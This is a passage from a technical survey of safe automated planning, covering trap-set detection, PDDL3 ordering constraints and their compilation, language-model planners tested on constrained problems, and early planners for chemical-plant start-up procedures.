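The diagram leaves out the valve settings in the top row. If a depth-first planner cleans the drain first, it can then try all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 valve settings. In each one, it considers lighting the burner, finds a hazard and discards that option. It backtracks only after this, and if it flushes the filter next, it repeats the same work.

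An estimate of the distance to the goal doesn't help if it ignores φ, because every state in the trap looks one step away from lighting the burner. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) describes similar behavior in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where a search can stay in a dead end until other branches look better. A breadth-first planner would find the two-step plan early. But if the cylinder is empty at the start, no safe plan exists. Any planner that relies on pruning alone has to visit all 1,024 states to prove this, and each additional valve doubles that number.

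### Trap sets

A short formula can describe a whole region of dead ends. In *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends*, Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner (2016) look for formulas that stay true forever once they become true. If such a formula conflicts with the goal, the planner can discard every state that satisfies it. In Sokoban, for example, the player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in the wrong corner stays there.

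This wouldn't catch the furnace problem, because the goal is still reachable if hazards don't matter. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore include φ in the definition. A set of states is a trap set for φ if

1. every goal state in the set is hazardous, and
2. every action that leads out of the set starts or ends in a hazardous state.

A plan that starts in a trap set can't reach the goal safely, whether it stays inside the set or leaves. In the furnace problem, the states where the cylinder is empty and the furnace is unpurged form a trap set that covers both regions of 1,024 states.

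One way to find trap sets is to compute them before the search begins:

1. List all combinations of *k* facts, together with the combinations in φ.
2. Remove every combination that a safe goal state could satisfy.
3. Remove every combination from which an action could lead to a state that no remaining combination covers, unless the action could start only in a hazardous state. Repeat this until nothing changes.

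With *k* = 2, the second step removes "cylinder empty and burner lit", since the furnace might have been purged. The third step removes "cylinder empty and burner unlit", since lighting the burner could lead to the combination just removed. "Cylinder empty and furnace unpurged" remains because purging requires a full cylinder, no other action changes either fact, and any goal state with an unpurged furnace is hazardous. The planner can then reject both regions without exploring them.

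The number of combinations grows quickly with their size. A hundred facts give up to 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million combinations of four. In Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner's tests, which had no avoid conditions, using single facts raised the number of problems that a breadth-first planner solved from 51 to 70. Using pairs also raised it to 70, but the average solution time was 178 seconds instead of 4.

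### Learning from failed searches

The planner can instead learn trap sets as it searches, without a fixed *k*. Steinmetz and colleagues adapted this method from Steinmetz and Hoffmann's *Search and Learn* (2017). Once the planner has explored a group of states and discarded everything that leads out of the group, it has proved that the group is a trap set. It then looks for a shorter description of the group that may also cover other states.

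For each state in the group, the planner starts with a single fact that conflicts with the goal. It adds more facts from that state only while some action could still lead out of the set. After exploring the states that follow cleaning the drain, it starts with "burner unlit". Lighting the burner might reach the goal safely, so it adds "furnace unpurged". Purging is still possible, so it adds "cylinder empty", and now no safe action leads out. These three facts also describe the states that follow flushing the filter, so the planner rejects that region as soon as it reaches it, though it had to explore the first region in full.

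Testing the two trap-set conditions exactly is coNP-complete, so the planner uses simpler, stricter tests. These tests can miss a trap set, but they never make the planner discard a state that has a safe plan. They also require φ to be written as a list of alternative combinations, which can be exponentially longer than the original formula.

### Grouping states into blocks

Steinmetz and colleagues' other method divides the states into blocks. Each block allows certain values for each variable, such as "cylinder empty, furnace unpurged, any valve settings". One block leads to another if an action leads from some state in the first to some state in the second. The planner can discard every state in a block if every path from that block to the goal passes through a block that contains only hazardous states.

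The planner starts with a single block and refines it. It finds a path through the blocks to the goal, tries the same actions from the real initial state, and splits a block wherever the real path differs from the path through the blocks. The "integrated" version takes account of φ by also splitting a block when the real path enters a hazardous state, so that one of the new blocks contains only hazardous states. The "detached" version looks for any hazardous state in the blocks along the path before trying the actions.

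The paper illustrates the process with three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, which can be pictured as switches. All three are off at the start, and the goal is to turn on *z*. Turning on *z* requires *x* to be on, and turning on *x* requires *y* to be on. The condition φ is "*y* on". If the blocks ignore *x*, there is a direct path from the start to the goal. When the planner tries that path, *z* won't turn on because *x* is off, so the planner splits the starting block according to *x*. After the split, every path to the goal turns on *y* first, which proves that no safe plan exists.

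### The 2022 experiments

Steinmetz and colleagues tested these methods on 573 problems with a safe plan and 290 without one. Some of the problems came from six existing planning domains whose action descriptions already contained a hidden avoid condition, which the researchers rewrote as an explicit formula. In one domain, for example, a fridge must not run while its compressor has loose screws.

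The other problems involved transport on a road map. To build an avoid condition, a program found a safe plan, forbade a random combination of two or three roads that the plan used, and repeated this until no safe plan was left. This produced an unsolvable problem, and removing the last forbidden combination produced a solvable one.

The baselines were state pruning and three translations into ordinary planning. The first translation added "not φ" to the preconditions and the goal, the second tracked φ with a two-state automaton, and the third defined a new fact that is true whenever φ is. All the planners searched forward, with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. The table shows how many problems each method solved. The abstraction rows use a limit of 25,000 blocks.

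| Method | Find any safe plan (of 573) | Find a cheapest safe plan (of 573) | Prove that none exists (of 290) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not φ" in preconditions | 43 | 34 | 37 |
| Automaton | 93 | 110 | 40 |
| New fact for φ | 152 | not possible | 65 |
| State pruning | 271 | 192 | 83 |
| Trap sets from pairs of facts | 279 | 196 | 125 |
| Trap sets from triples | 273 | 194 | 137 |
| Learned trap sets | 269 | 194 | 107 |
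| Pairs and learning together | 279 | 198 | 139 |
| Abstraction, integrated | 262 | 184 | 86 |
| Abstraction, detached | 162 | 88 | 100 |

Trap sets helped most when no safe plan existed. Combining pairs with learning proved this absence for 139 problems, compared with 83 for state pruning. On the problems both methods could solve, the combination visited about 216 times fewer states (geometric mean). Of the 64 unsolvable Rovers problems, state pruning alone proved none unsolvable, while triples proved 22.

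When a safe plan existed, the best methods found only eight more plans than state pruning, and some found fewer. Triples solved 11 of the 24 fridge problems, compared with 21 for pruning. Learning alone solved 47 of the 116 Transport problems, compared with 52 for pruning. Three of the domains, including the fridge domain, contain no traps, so time spent looking for them is wasted. The detached abstraction often took too long to build.

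The benchmark favors methods that predict hazards, because the road problems make up 242 of the 290 unsolvable cases and their avoid conditions were built to block one plan after another. A real plant might have far fewer traps. State pruning is therefore a sensible default. Adding trap sets from pairs takes fairly little computation and is especially worthwhile if the planner may have to prove that no safe procedure exists.

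The poor results for preconditions may be partly due to the standard translator, which had to expand "not φ" into a list of alternatives for every action, potentially making the problem exponentially larger. Steinmetz and colleagues did not test TCORE's regressed preconditions, and Mantenoglou and colleagues did not test state pruning, so neither study shows which method works better.

### Actions with several possible outcomes

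Much of the later work on dead ends concerns actions whose outcome the planner can't predict, so a solution is a policy instead of a sequence of actions. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023) forbids any action that might lead to an unsafe state. In its example, a robot moves on a five-by-five grid whose outer cells are unsafe, and a move to the right can end in any of three cells. The first move to the right is allowed because all three cells are safe, but from two of them a second is forbidden because it might reach the edge. The rule guarantees only that the next state is safe. If the robot starts in an unsafe state, the planner finds a solution only if the robot can restore safety in one step.

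When PR2, the planner in *PRP Rebooted* (2023), finds a dead end, it drops facts from the state's description for as long as a simplified test still shows that the goal is unreachable. It then regresses the shorter description through every action and outcome that could lead to a matching state, and forbids those actions in the states where they could do so, which works somewhat like adding preconditions.

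Methods for predictable actions are also useful when outcomes are unpredictable. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) considers a simplified problem in which the planner can choose each action's outcome. Any dead end in that problem is also a dead end in the original, though the original can have others. The same reasoning applies to traps, because if no safe plan exists when the planner can choose the outcomes, none exists when it can't.

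*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) shows how to turn the problem of avoiding certain "fail states" forever into one of reaching an ordinary goal. Every action in a safe state gets an extra possible outcome, an artificial goal state, while every action in a fail state leads back to the same fail state. Assuming that any outcome that stays possible eventually happens, a policy is certain to reach the artificial goal exactly when it avoids the fail states. A planner such as PR2 can then solve the problem. But avoiding hazards forever is easier than reaching a real goal safely. For example, an operator with an empty cylinder could open and close sampling valves forever without creating a hazard, but would never reach the goal of lighting the burner.

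### Forward search or partially ordered plans

Forward search checks for hazards exactly and quickly, even when actions have conditional effects. For partially ordered plans, the joint test is exact only under narrower conditions, and the general problem is NP-hard. Forward search can also prove that no safe plan exists, as it did for up to 139 of the 290 unsolvable problems. A planner like UCPOP may instead keep adding steps forever.

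But the forward check covers only one sequence. In the methane and chlorine example, a forward planner might return "compressor, methane, heater, chlorine". If the methane supply is late, the operator has to wait, although starting the heater first would also be safe. The partially ordered plan permits both orders. A program could loosen a forward plan by removing ordering constraints one at a time, but it would need the joint test to check that each removal was safe. A partially ordered plan gives the operator more freedom by definition, but how much that would help is less certain, and none of these experiments measured it.

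Being able to insert steps changes how much work the planner has to repeat, but not which problems it can solve in principle. The argument for insertion is based on examples like the truck problem, with no measurement of how much search it saves over a modern forward planner.

Heuristics generally favor forward search because a complete state gives the planner a good basis for estimating the distance to the goal. In 2002, Batres and colleagues considered exhaustive forward search too slow for practical use, but state pruning has since found safe plans for 271 of 573 test problems. Estimates that ignore φ can still mislead a planner. In the truck problem, they would suggest that the goal is two steps away when the shortest safe plan has four. A hazard test on a partially ordered plan may guide the planner better because it identifies facts the planner could change, such as "hopper open", though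 this advantage is untested in these studies.

The closest to a direct comparison is Bonassi and colleagues' test of TCORE against planners that handle PDDL3 constraints themselves. One of these was OPTIC, a successor to POPF that searches forward but leaves the order of some steps open. OPTIC solved 228 of 416 problems, while TCORE combined with an ordinary forward planner solved 311. In the Openstacks domain, where no later action could repair a violated constraint, they solved 89 and 88 of 90 problems. However, OPTIC doesn't insert steps in the middle of a plan to remove hazards, so this result is weak evidence of how the Chemical Engineering Planner's method would compare.

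## Conditions on the order of events

An avoid condition applies to one state at a time, but some dangers depend on what happened earlier. In the chlorine plant, forbidding "chlorine on and methane off" prevents methane from entering where chlorine is already present, but it also forbids running chlorine alone. Suppose the operators sometimes need to run chlorine alone to test the inlet, and that stopping a gas also clears it from the system.

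| Plan | States |
|---|---|
| Start chlorine, stop chlorine, start methane, start chlorine | neither, chlorine, neither, methane, both |
| Start methane, stop methane, start chlorine, start methane | neither, methane, neither, chlorine, both |

The plan in the top row follows the rule, and the plan below it breaks the rule in its last step. But both plans pass through the same four states. An avoid condition rules out a plan if it is true in any state the plan passes through, so it either rules out both plans or permits both.

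A precondition can enforce this rule. If *start methane* requires chlorine to be off, the planner rejects only the plan that breaks the rule. This works because the state just before the step contains all the information needed to check the rule.

Other rules depend on events further in the past. Before lighting a furnace, an operator has to flush it with nitrogen and then turn the nitrogen off. If the model contains only the facts "nitrogen flowing" and "burner lit", the state just before ignition is the same whether or not the operator flushed the furnace. In the earlier furnace example, the modeler avoided this problem by manually adding the fact "purged", which records that the flushing took place.

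### Four PDDL3 operators

PDDL3 has operators that describe such histories directly. In the table, *s*ᵢ ⊨ φ means that φ is true in *s*ᵢ, and every index lies between 0 and *n*.

| Constraint | Holds for *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ if and only if |
|---|---|
| (sometime φ) | ∃*i*: *s*ᵢ ⊨ φ |
| (at-most-once φ) | ∀*i*: if *s*ᵢ ⊨ φ, then ∃*j* ≥ *i* such that φ is true from *s*ᵢ to *s*ⱼ and false in every state after *s*ⱼ |
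| (sometime-before φ ψ) | ∀*i*: if *s*ᵢ ⊨ φ, then ∃*j* < *i*: *s*ⱼ ⊨ ψ |
| (sometime-after φ ψ) | ∀*i*: if *s*ᵢ ⊨ φ, then ∃*j* ≥ *i*: *s*ⱼ ⊨ ψ |

The order of the arguments in *sometime-before* is easy to misread. The constraint (sometime-before burner-lit nitrogen-flowing) requires the nitrogen to flow in a strictly earlier state than the one in which the burner is lit, whereas (sometime-after φ ψ) allows ψ to hold in the same state as φ or a later one. Both constraints hold automatically if their first argument never becomes true.

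Suppose methane is on at the start. The operator stops it, starts chlorine and then restarts the methane, which produces four states.

| State | Methane on | Chlorine on |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ | yes | no |
| *s*₁ | no | no |
| *s*₂ | no | yes |
| *s*₃ | yes | yes |

The constraint (sometime-before chlorine-on methane-on) holds because methane was on in *s*₀, before chlorine was on in *s*₂ and *s*₃. But the last step adds methane to chlorine, which the rule forbids. The constraint allows this because it requires only that methane was on at some earlier point, even if it has since stopped.

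The constraint (at-most-once methane-on) fails because methane is on in *s*₀, off in *s*₁ and on again in *s*₃. Together, the two constraints rule out every plan that adds methane to chlorine, because chlorine can start only after methane has been on, and methane can't restart once it has stopped. They also forbid testing the chlorine inlet first, so the precondition on *start methane* fits this rule better.

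*Sometime-before* works well when the earlier event only has to happen once. It would be too weak for a furnace that has to be purged before every ignition, since a single purge satisfies it for the rest of the plan. A "purged" fact that becomes false whenever fuel enters would handle repeated ignitions.

The operators also differ in when a planner can reject a plan. Marzal, Babli and colleagues (2017), in *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks*, point out that a planner can check *always*, *sometime-before* and *at-most-once* on any partial plan. If a forward planner has lit the burner without first flushing the furnace, no later action can undo the violation. A planner can reject a plan for violating *sometime* or *sometime-after* only when the plan is finished, because until then a later action might still supply the missing event.

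PDDL3 has further operators for deadlines and periods of time, but it doesn't allow one operator inside another. Marzal and colleagues also note that it can't express a deadline measured from the end of a condition, such as "restart the fan within ten minutes of the alarm stopping".

### Adding memory facts

A program can add the necessary history to the states automatically. TCORE, which turns *always* constraints into preconditions, handles the other operators with *memory facts*. For (sometime-before φ ψ), it adds a fact, seen(ψ), that becomes true when ψ first becomes true and then stays true. Let R(ψ, *a*) be the regression of ψ through action *a*, the condition under which ψ is true after *a*. Each action *a* receives

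- a conditional effect: if R(ψ, *a*) is true, *a* makes seen(ψ) true;
- a precondition: if R(φ, *a*) is true, seen(ψ) must already be true.

If ψ is true in the initial state, seen(ψ) starts out true. If φ is true in the initial state, the program reports that no plan exists, because ψ can't have been true earlier.

For the furnace, φ is "burner lit" and ψ is "nitrogen flowing". The table shows how the translation changes three actions.

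| Action | R(nitrogen flowing, *a*) | R(burner lit, *a*) | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open nitrogen | true | burner lit | Effect: seen(nitrogen) |
| Close nitrogen | false | burner lit | None |
| Light burner | nitrogen flowing | true | Precondition: seen(nitrogen) |

If regressing a formula through an action leaves it unchanged, the action doesn't affect the formula, so the program can omit the new precondition. For example, *open nitrogen* needs no new precondition because it can't light the burner.

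At the start, seen(nitrogen) is false, so the planner can't light the burner. Opening the nitrogen valve makes seen(nitrogen) true, and it stays true after the valve is closed. The planner can then light the burner, although the nitrogen is no longer flowing. The state before ignition now differs from the initial state by one fact. Any planner that supports conditional effects and this kind of precondition can solve the translated problem.

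The other operators need similar additions. For *sometime*, a memory fact becomes true when φ does, and the goal requires that fact. For *sometime-after*, the goal also requires a memory fact, which becomes false when φ is true without ψ and true again when ψ follows. For *at-most-once*, a memory fact records that φ has been true, and a new precondition blocks any action that would make φ true again after it has become false.

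### Automata and temporal landmarks

A planner can also track a constraint with a finite automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads the plan's states in order. The automaton for (sometime-before φ ψ) begins in the state "waiting". If φ becomes true while it is in that state, it moves to "failed". Otherwise, if ψ becomes true, it moves to "satisfied". It never leaves either of these two states. The planner stores the automaton's current state alongside the ordinary facts and rejects any plan that moves the automaton to "failed".

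For this constraint, the automaton stores the same information as seen(ψ). Automata can also handle nested conditions written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a general language for describing sequences, but a complicated formula may need a very large automaton. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) applies temporal-logic compilation to robots, whose planners must choose both actions and physical movements.

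Marzal and colleagues instead use landmarks, facts that must be true at some point in every solution. Their planner, TempLM, gives the earliest and latest times each landmark can become true. In one example, a truck has to deliver a crate from depot D0 to D2 within 25 time units. The shortest route goes through D3, each half takes 10 units to drive, and unloading takes 2. The truck must reach D2 by time 23 and D3 by time 13, and leave D0 by time 3. If the deadline were 20, the planner could report without searching that no solution exists, since the delivery takes at least 22 units.

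Constraints on order add further landmarks and limits. *Sometime* makes φ a landmark. If φ is already a landmark, (sometime-before φ ψ) makes ψ one too, and ψ's latest starting time can't be later than φ's. *At-most-once* adds no landmark, but it can determine the order of other events. Suppose crates at D1 and D3 have to trade places, and the truck may visit D3 only once. The truck has to collect the crate from D1 first, so that it can unload that crate and load the other during its single visit to D3.

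Landmarks can reveal early that a plan will miss a requirement, whereas a memory fact only records what has happened so far. But TempLM needs an upper limit on the plan's duration, and the looser the limit, the less it can infer. Constraints with deadlines benefit most.

### Translating constraints without listing every action

Planning models usually describe actions with parameters, such as "pick up block *x*". TCORE first *grounds* the problem by copying each action for every permitted combination of objects. Mantenoglou and colleagues give the example of an action that picks up a tower of two blocks. This action needs one copy for every ordered pair of blocks, so a hundred blocks would require 9,900 copies.

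A *lifted* translation keeps the parameters and changes only the general description of each action. Mantenoglou and colleagues developed two such methods. One of them, LiftedTCORE, uses regression and adds equations between parameters where needed. For example, if block 1 must never be on the table, the new precondition for "put down *x*" includes *x* ≠ block 1.

The Lifted Constraint Compiler (LCC) does not use regression and adds the same conditions to every action, so the planner detects each violation one step after it occurs. To check the final state, LCC requires every plan to end with an extra action, *fin*, which has the same added preconditions.

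The 280 problems used to compare these methods came from the seven domains of the latest International Planning Competition, including folding, Rubik's Cube and a puzzle with sliding robots. Each problem had one constraint, and only 41 of the constraints were of the *always* type. Half the constraints named particular objects, and the other half used "every" or "some". The baselines were TCORE and LTL-C, a lifted program based on automata. The forward planner LAMA ran on the translated problems with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory. LTL-C did not support the actions in two domains, so the last column covers only the other five.

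| Translation | All seven domains (of 280) | Five domains (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| LCC | 246 | 173 |
| TCORE | 245 | 173 |
| LiftedTCORE | 238 | 165 |
| LTL-C | not supported | 158 |

The lifted translations contained seven or eight actions on average, compared with about 21,000 for TCORE, and took less than a tenth of a second to produce instead of about five seconds. The smaller translations didn't help LAMA solve more problems, because LAMA grounds each problem itself. A planner that keeps the parameters might benefit more, but Mantenoglou and colleagues note that such planners still offer limited support for the complex conditions these translations create.

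The choice of problems also limits the result. The generator kept a problem only if another planner had found its shortest plan using LiftedTCORE, so the test left out problems too hard for that combination. On an older benchmark, where problems can have hundreds of constraints, the lifted methods did badly. In the three domains that all four programs could handle, TCORE solved 194 problems, LTL-C 137, LCC 49 and LiftedTCORE 39. The lifted methods put so many conditions into each action that LAMA often ran out of memory before it started searching. TCORE is therefore the safer choice for a plant with many rules, unless the number of objects makes grounding impractical.

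### Language models as planners

A language model can write a plan from an ordinary description of the problem, without a formal model or a search. Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, tested how well models do this under PDDL3 constraints. Their program, LexiCon, creates problems in four steps:

1. It generates a problem without constraints and finds its shortest plan.
2. It adds constraints that this plan violates, checking that they are consistent and not redundant.
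3. It uses TCORE's lifted variant and an optimal planner to find the shortest plan that satisfies the constraints.
4. It translates the problem into English from templates.

In one example, an agent has to reach a red ball in a set of rooms. The shortest plan has four actions. With three constraints, one of which keeps the green door locked, the shortest plan has 14 actions.

The test had 150 problems in each of five environments: stacking blocks, delivering packages, moving through rooms, pushing boxes and doing household tasks. Each problem had 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 constraints. LexiCon checked each model's plan by simulating it on the translated problem and then compared its length with the shortest plan's.

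Five of the models generated reasoning before answering: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Their success fell sharply as the number of constraints grew. The table gives o3's results for stacking blocks, published in October 2025.

| Constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest valid plan found by o3 | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

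With ten constraints, most models failed to find a valid plan of any length for most problems. The four models tested without extended reasoning (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) never found a shortest plan for a problem with more than one constraint.

These scores don't isolate the effect of the constraints, because problems with more constraints also had longer solutions. Many errors had nothing to do with order. In the red-ball problem, for example, o3 tried to pick up a box that the agent wasn't facing. R1, however, did ignore a constraint on where the box had to go. LexiCon replaced incorrectly written actions with the closest valid ones, which may have changed some plans. With ten constraints, it did this for 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's box-pushing plans. The optimal planner solved every problem, but LexiCon could include only problems that this planner could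 solve.

### Newer models and formal checks

Two 2026 studies test newer models on four domains: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, carrying objects with grippers and tightening nuts. In *SafeGen-LLM* (February 2026), Fan, Xu and colleagues checked plans with VAL, a program that simulates a plan and tests its preconditions, constraints and goal. GPT-5 Nano produced valid plans for 18% of the block problems, 20% of the ferry problems and 94% of the gripper problems. After training on similar problems, Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, produced valid plans for 88% to 100% of the problems, depending on the domain. GPT-5 Nano had no such training, so the comparison reflects the effect of training on these domains more than a general difference in ability.

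In the same study, GPT-5.2 solved all 96 large block and gripper problems, while the planner OPTIC solved 53 within its limit of 300 seconds per problem. But the study doesn't state whether these problems had constraints, so the result is only weak evidence about planning under constraints.

*SLoSa* (October 2026), by Xu, Fan and colleagues, includes more recent models. It kept a problem only if the constraint ruled out the plan that a classical planner had found without the constraint, and if another plan satisfied the constraint. For example, one constraint required nut 1 to be tight before nut 2. The table gives the results for 200 prompts.

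| Model | Valid plan | Failed precondition | Violated constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 73.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.0% | 55.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 70.5% | 25.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 76.0% | 22.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining plans missed the goal or had formatting errors. The low scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 probably understate what these models can do, because they had to give the plan without writing out any reasoning first.

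The last column is also easy to misread because the checker stopped at the first kind of error and never tested the constraints on a plan with a failed precondition. Only 54 of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans could run to the end, and one of those violated a constraint. The constraints weren't trivial, however. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on plans for unconstrained problems, 35 of its plans reached the goal, and 28 of those violated a constraint.

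A formal checker can also be used during planning. In a system called SafePilot, the checker rejects an invalid plan and describes the error, and the model then tries again. The system accepts only plans that pass every check, but the model may not find one. With SafePilot, untrained Qwen3-14B succeeded on 25% of Fan and colleagues' problems, compared with 97.5% after training. In the later study, three rounds of checking raised the trained Llama-8B's score from 74% to only 77.5%.

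Checking a plan is much easier than planning because the sequence of states is already known, so a program can evaluate all four operators in a single pass. Writing the constraints correctly may be harder. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), models tested on an older benchmark usually wrote PDDL with valid syntax, but most of it had the wrong meaning. If a model reverses the arguments of *sometime-before*, the checker will approve plans whose events happen in the wrong order.

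*As You Wish* (2026) checks plans for farm robots against LTL specifications that a language model generates separately. This can catch an error in the plan, but may miss one if both models misunderstand the instruction in the same way. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) instead checks each plan against a reference description in PDDL, which can expose a mistranslated rule. Outside a benchmark, an engineer would have to write and check that reference first.

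## Early planners for chemical plant procedures

In the 1970s and 1980s, long before PDDL3, chemical engineers were building planners that followed ordering rules and avoided forbidden mixtures. Their field became known as *operating procedure synthesis*, the automatic generation of the sequence of valve, pump and equipment operations that takes a plant from one condition to another. The program has to find the operations as well as order them, whereas a scheduling program is given the operations and only decides when each one happens.

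In steady production, a plant stays close to one state, which its designers have studied in detail. During start-up and shutdown it passes through many others, with vessels half full, equipment still cold and leftover chemicals in the pipes. Batres and colleagues cite a count by the High Pressure Gas Safety Institute of Japan, in which 46% of petrochemical plant accidents between 1952 and 1990 happened during these transitions. The count is old, and judging how dangerous the transitions are also requires knowing how much time plants spend in them. If they took up 5% of the time, for example, accidents would be about 16 times as frequent per hour during transitions as in steady production.

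Engineers also tend to write the procedures late. *AI applications in process design, operation and safety* (Hutton, Ponton and Waters, 1990) describes a six-stage safety review at the chemical company ICI. The third stage requires a diagram of every pipe, including those used only for start-up and shutdown, but the reviewers don't check until the fourth stage that the operating procedures exist. Engineers may therefore discover late that a purge line is missing, and according to Batres and colleagues, designers leave out such lines too often.

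The most direct way to automate the task is to draw a graph of all the plant's states, with an arrow for each action, and look for a path from the start to the goal. Two research groups proposed this in the early 1980s. But even a small plant with 17 valves has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations of open and closed valves, each with 17 arrows out of it. An engineer who spent one minute on each state would need almost 2,200 hours, and the graph still wouldn't show what was in the pipes. Most researchers therefore wrote programs that compute states as needed and consider only a few possible actions. Many of their failures come from leaving out an action the procedure needs.

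### Draining a vessel before filling it

In *Synthesis of failure‐safe operations* (1974), Rivas and Rudd developed methods that take a list of dangerous events and a set of operating goals and produce a sequence of valve openings and closings. In *Man-Machine Synthesis of Disaster-Resistant Operations* (1975), they added that operators need such sequences quickly during a disaster, when the logic is too complicated to work out by hand.

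As Batres and colleagues describe it, the planner recognizes five kinds of unsafe situation. The examples in the table are invented.

| Unsafe situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Two or more chemicals mix | Methane meets chlorine |
| Fluid flows between two particular units | A reactor empties into a storage tank |
| A particular flow stops | A reactor loses its cooling water |
| A chemical reaches a particular outlet | Solvent runs into a drain |
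| A chemical enters a particular unit | Water gets into a compressor |

Each of these describes a single state of the plant, so each can serve as an avoid condition. Most later plant planners could represent only some of them.

The planner works forward and never backtracks. At each point it looks for a valve operation that is possible, safe and useful for a goal. If every useful operation would create a dangerous mixture, it adds a step that drains the unit. In one of the review's examples, the goal is to trap dough in a mixer that is full of cleaning water. Opening the inlet would let the dough in, but it would mix with the water. The planner therefore opens the drain, closes it again so that the dough can't escape, and then opens the inlet.

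The planner has no similar remedy for the other four kinds of hazard. Suppose the only useful operation would cut off a reactor's cooling water, but a second pipe could supply the water instead. The planner can represent this danger, but its method of choosing actions doesn't consider opening the second pipe. Strimaitis partly solved this problem in a 1987 student project, with a program that could close a valve on a protected route once it had found another route for the flow.

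Choosing actions is difficult even when there is no hazard. If two closed valves block the same pipe, opening either one alone produces no flow, so the planner has no basis for opening the first. O'Shima addressed this in 1978 with a program that searches for a complete route through the pipes, opens every valve along it and closes the valves around it.

The planner can also run forever. Suppose liquid can flow from an inlet to an outlet either through valves 1 and 2 or through valves 3 and 4, and one of the goals is to isolate the pipe between valves 1 and 2. The solution is to open valves 3 and 4. But the planner may open valves 1 and 2 to start the flow, close them to isolate the pipe, and then open them again because the flow has stopped. All the actions it needs are available, so this is a failure of search. A check for repeated states would have detected the loop.

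### The methane and chlorine start-up

Fusillo and Powers's 1987 planner avoids such loops by selecting exactly one action for each goal that is false at the start. It then looks for a safe order for these actions, backtracking whenever an action would violate a constraint. Their main example is the methane and chlorine start-up, in which the heater can run only while the compressor is running, the gases must not mix in a cold system, and methane must not enter where chlorine is already present.

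The planner's global constraints can't express the last rule, because it concerns the order of events. But Hutton and colleagues explain that Fusillo and Powers also used *local constraints*, which apply to individual pieces of equipment and could keep the methane inlet shut while chlorine is present.

Suppose the planner tries the actions in the order heater, compressor, chlorine, methane. The search then goes as follows.

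| Action tried | Already running | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start heater | Nothing | Rejected: compressor is off |
| Start compressor | Nothing | Accepted |
| Start heater | Compressor | Accepted |
| Start chlorine | Compressor, heater | Accepted |
| Start methane | Compressor, heater, chlorine | Rejected: chlorine is already present |
| Start methane, after removing the chlorine step | Compressor, heater | Accepted |
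| Start chlorine | Compressor, heater, methane | Accepted |

The resulting order is compressor, heater, methane, chlorine, the same procedure Fusillo and Powers's planner proposed. The rule about mixing in a cold system has no effect here because the heater starts before either gas. If the planner tried the actions in the order compressor, methane, chlorine, heater, that rule would exclude chlorine until the heater was on.

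This example suits the planner because all four necessary actions correspond to goals, so the planner only has to find their order. If the only goal were to start the heater, the planner would fail. It would reject starting the heater while the compressor was off, and it would never consider starting the compressor, since that achieves no goal.

The planner can also return a wrong procedure. Suppose it has to compress a chemical and leave it at its starting temperature. Compression heats the chemical, so the procedure needs a cooling step. But the temperature is already correct at the start, so the planner selects no action for it and returns only "start compressor". Both errors occur because the planner chooses actions before examining what happens when they run.

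### The hypothetical end state

Fusillo and Powers tried to correct the first of these errors in 1988. Their new method starts by constructing a *hypothetical state*, which contains all the goals and every fact of the initial state that the goals don't contradict. For the heater problem, the method works like this:

1. At the start, the heater and compressor are both off. The goal is "heater on".
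2. The hypothetical state is "heater on, compressor off", which is hazardous.
3. The planner adds the goal "compressor on". The hypothetical state becomes "heater on, compressor on", which is safe.
4. The planner selects an action for each difference between the initial and hypothetical states, and backtracking puts the compressor first.

If no action has side effects, carrying out the selected actions leads exactly to the hypothetical state. If that state is unsafe, no ordering of the actions can work unless the goals change. This conclusion may not hold when actions have side effects, because the real final state may be safe even when the hypothetical one isn't.

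Fusillo and Powers developed the method for a narrower problem than the heater problem. *Computer‐Aided planning of purge operations* (Fusillo and Powers, 1988) describes a program that selects which chemicals to purge, which fluid to use and where the purged chemicals should go. Its example is the start-up of a hydrocarbon chlorination system. Batres and colleagues say that the published program could not solve the heater problem, although the method could.

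One of the method's two remaining weaknesses is that it assumes each action has only one effect. For example, if the planner adds a step that flushes a vessel with nitrogen, it doesn't check whether leaving nitrogen in the vessel is safe. This is a failure of representation, because the planner's hypothetical state never includes the leftover nitrogen.

The hypothetical state also gives no information about the states leading to it. In the truck-and-hopper problem, the hypothetical state is the goal state, which is safe, so the planner has no reason to close the hopper temporarily. Adding more effects to the model wouldn't help, because the planner would still choose actions based only on the states at the start and end of the plan.

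Another 1988 paper by Fusillo and Powers dealt differently with constraints that block a plan. According to Hutton and colleagues, the planner used a graph of how plant variables influence one another to choose which constraint to relax, and calculated the new limit numerically. This may help if the limit is a temperature that depends on other conditions. But a rule that keeps two explosive gases apart has no new limit to calculate, so the planner would still need another action.

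### Adding preconditions

A goal may also need several actions in a row. Tomita, Hwang and O'Shima's 1989 planner finds these sequences by working backward, selecting actions first for each goal and then for the preconditions of each action already selected. It keeps all these goals and preconditions in one consistent *subgoal state* and rejects any action that conflicts with that state.

However, a consistent state can give each unit only one condition. If a dirty vessel must be cleaned and then used for mixing, the subgoal state can't include both "clean and empty" and "in use". The planner therefore can't represent them as stages of the same procedure, even if all the actions are available.

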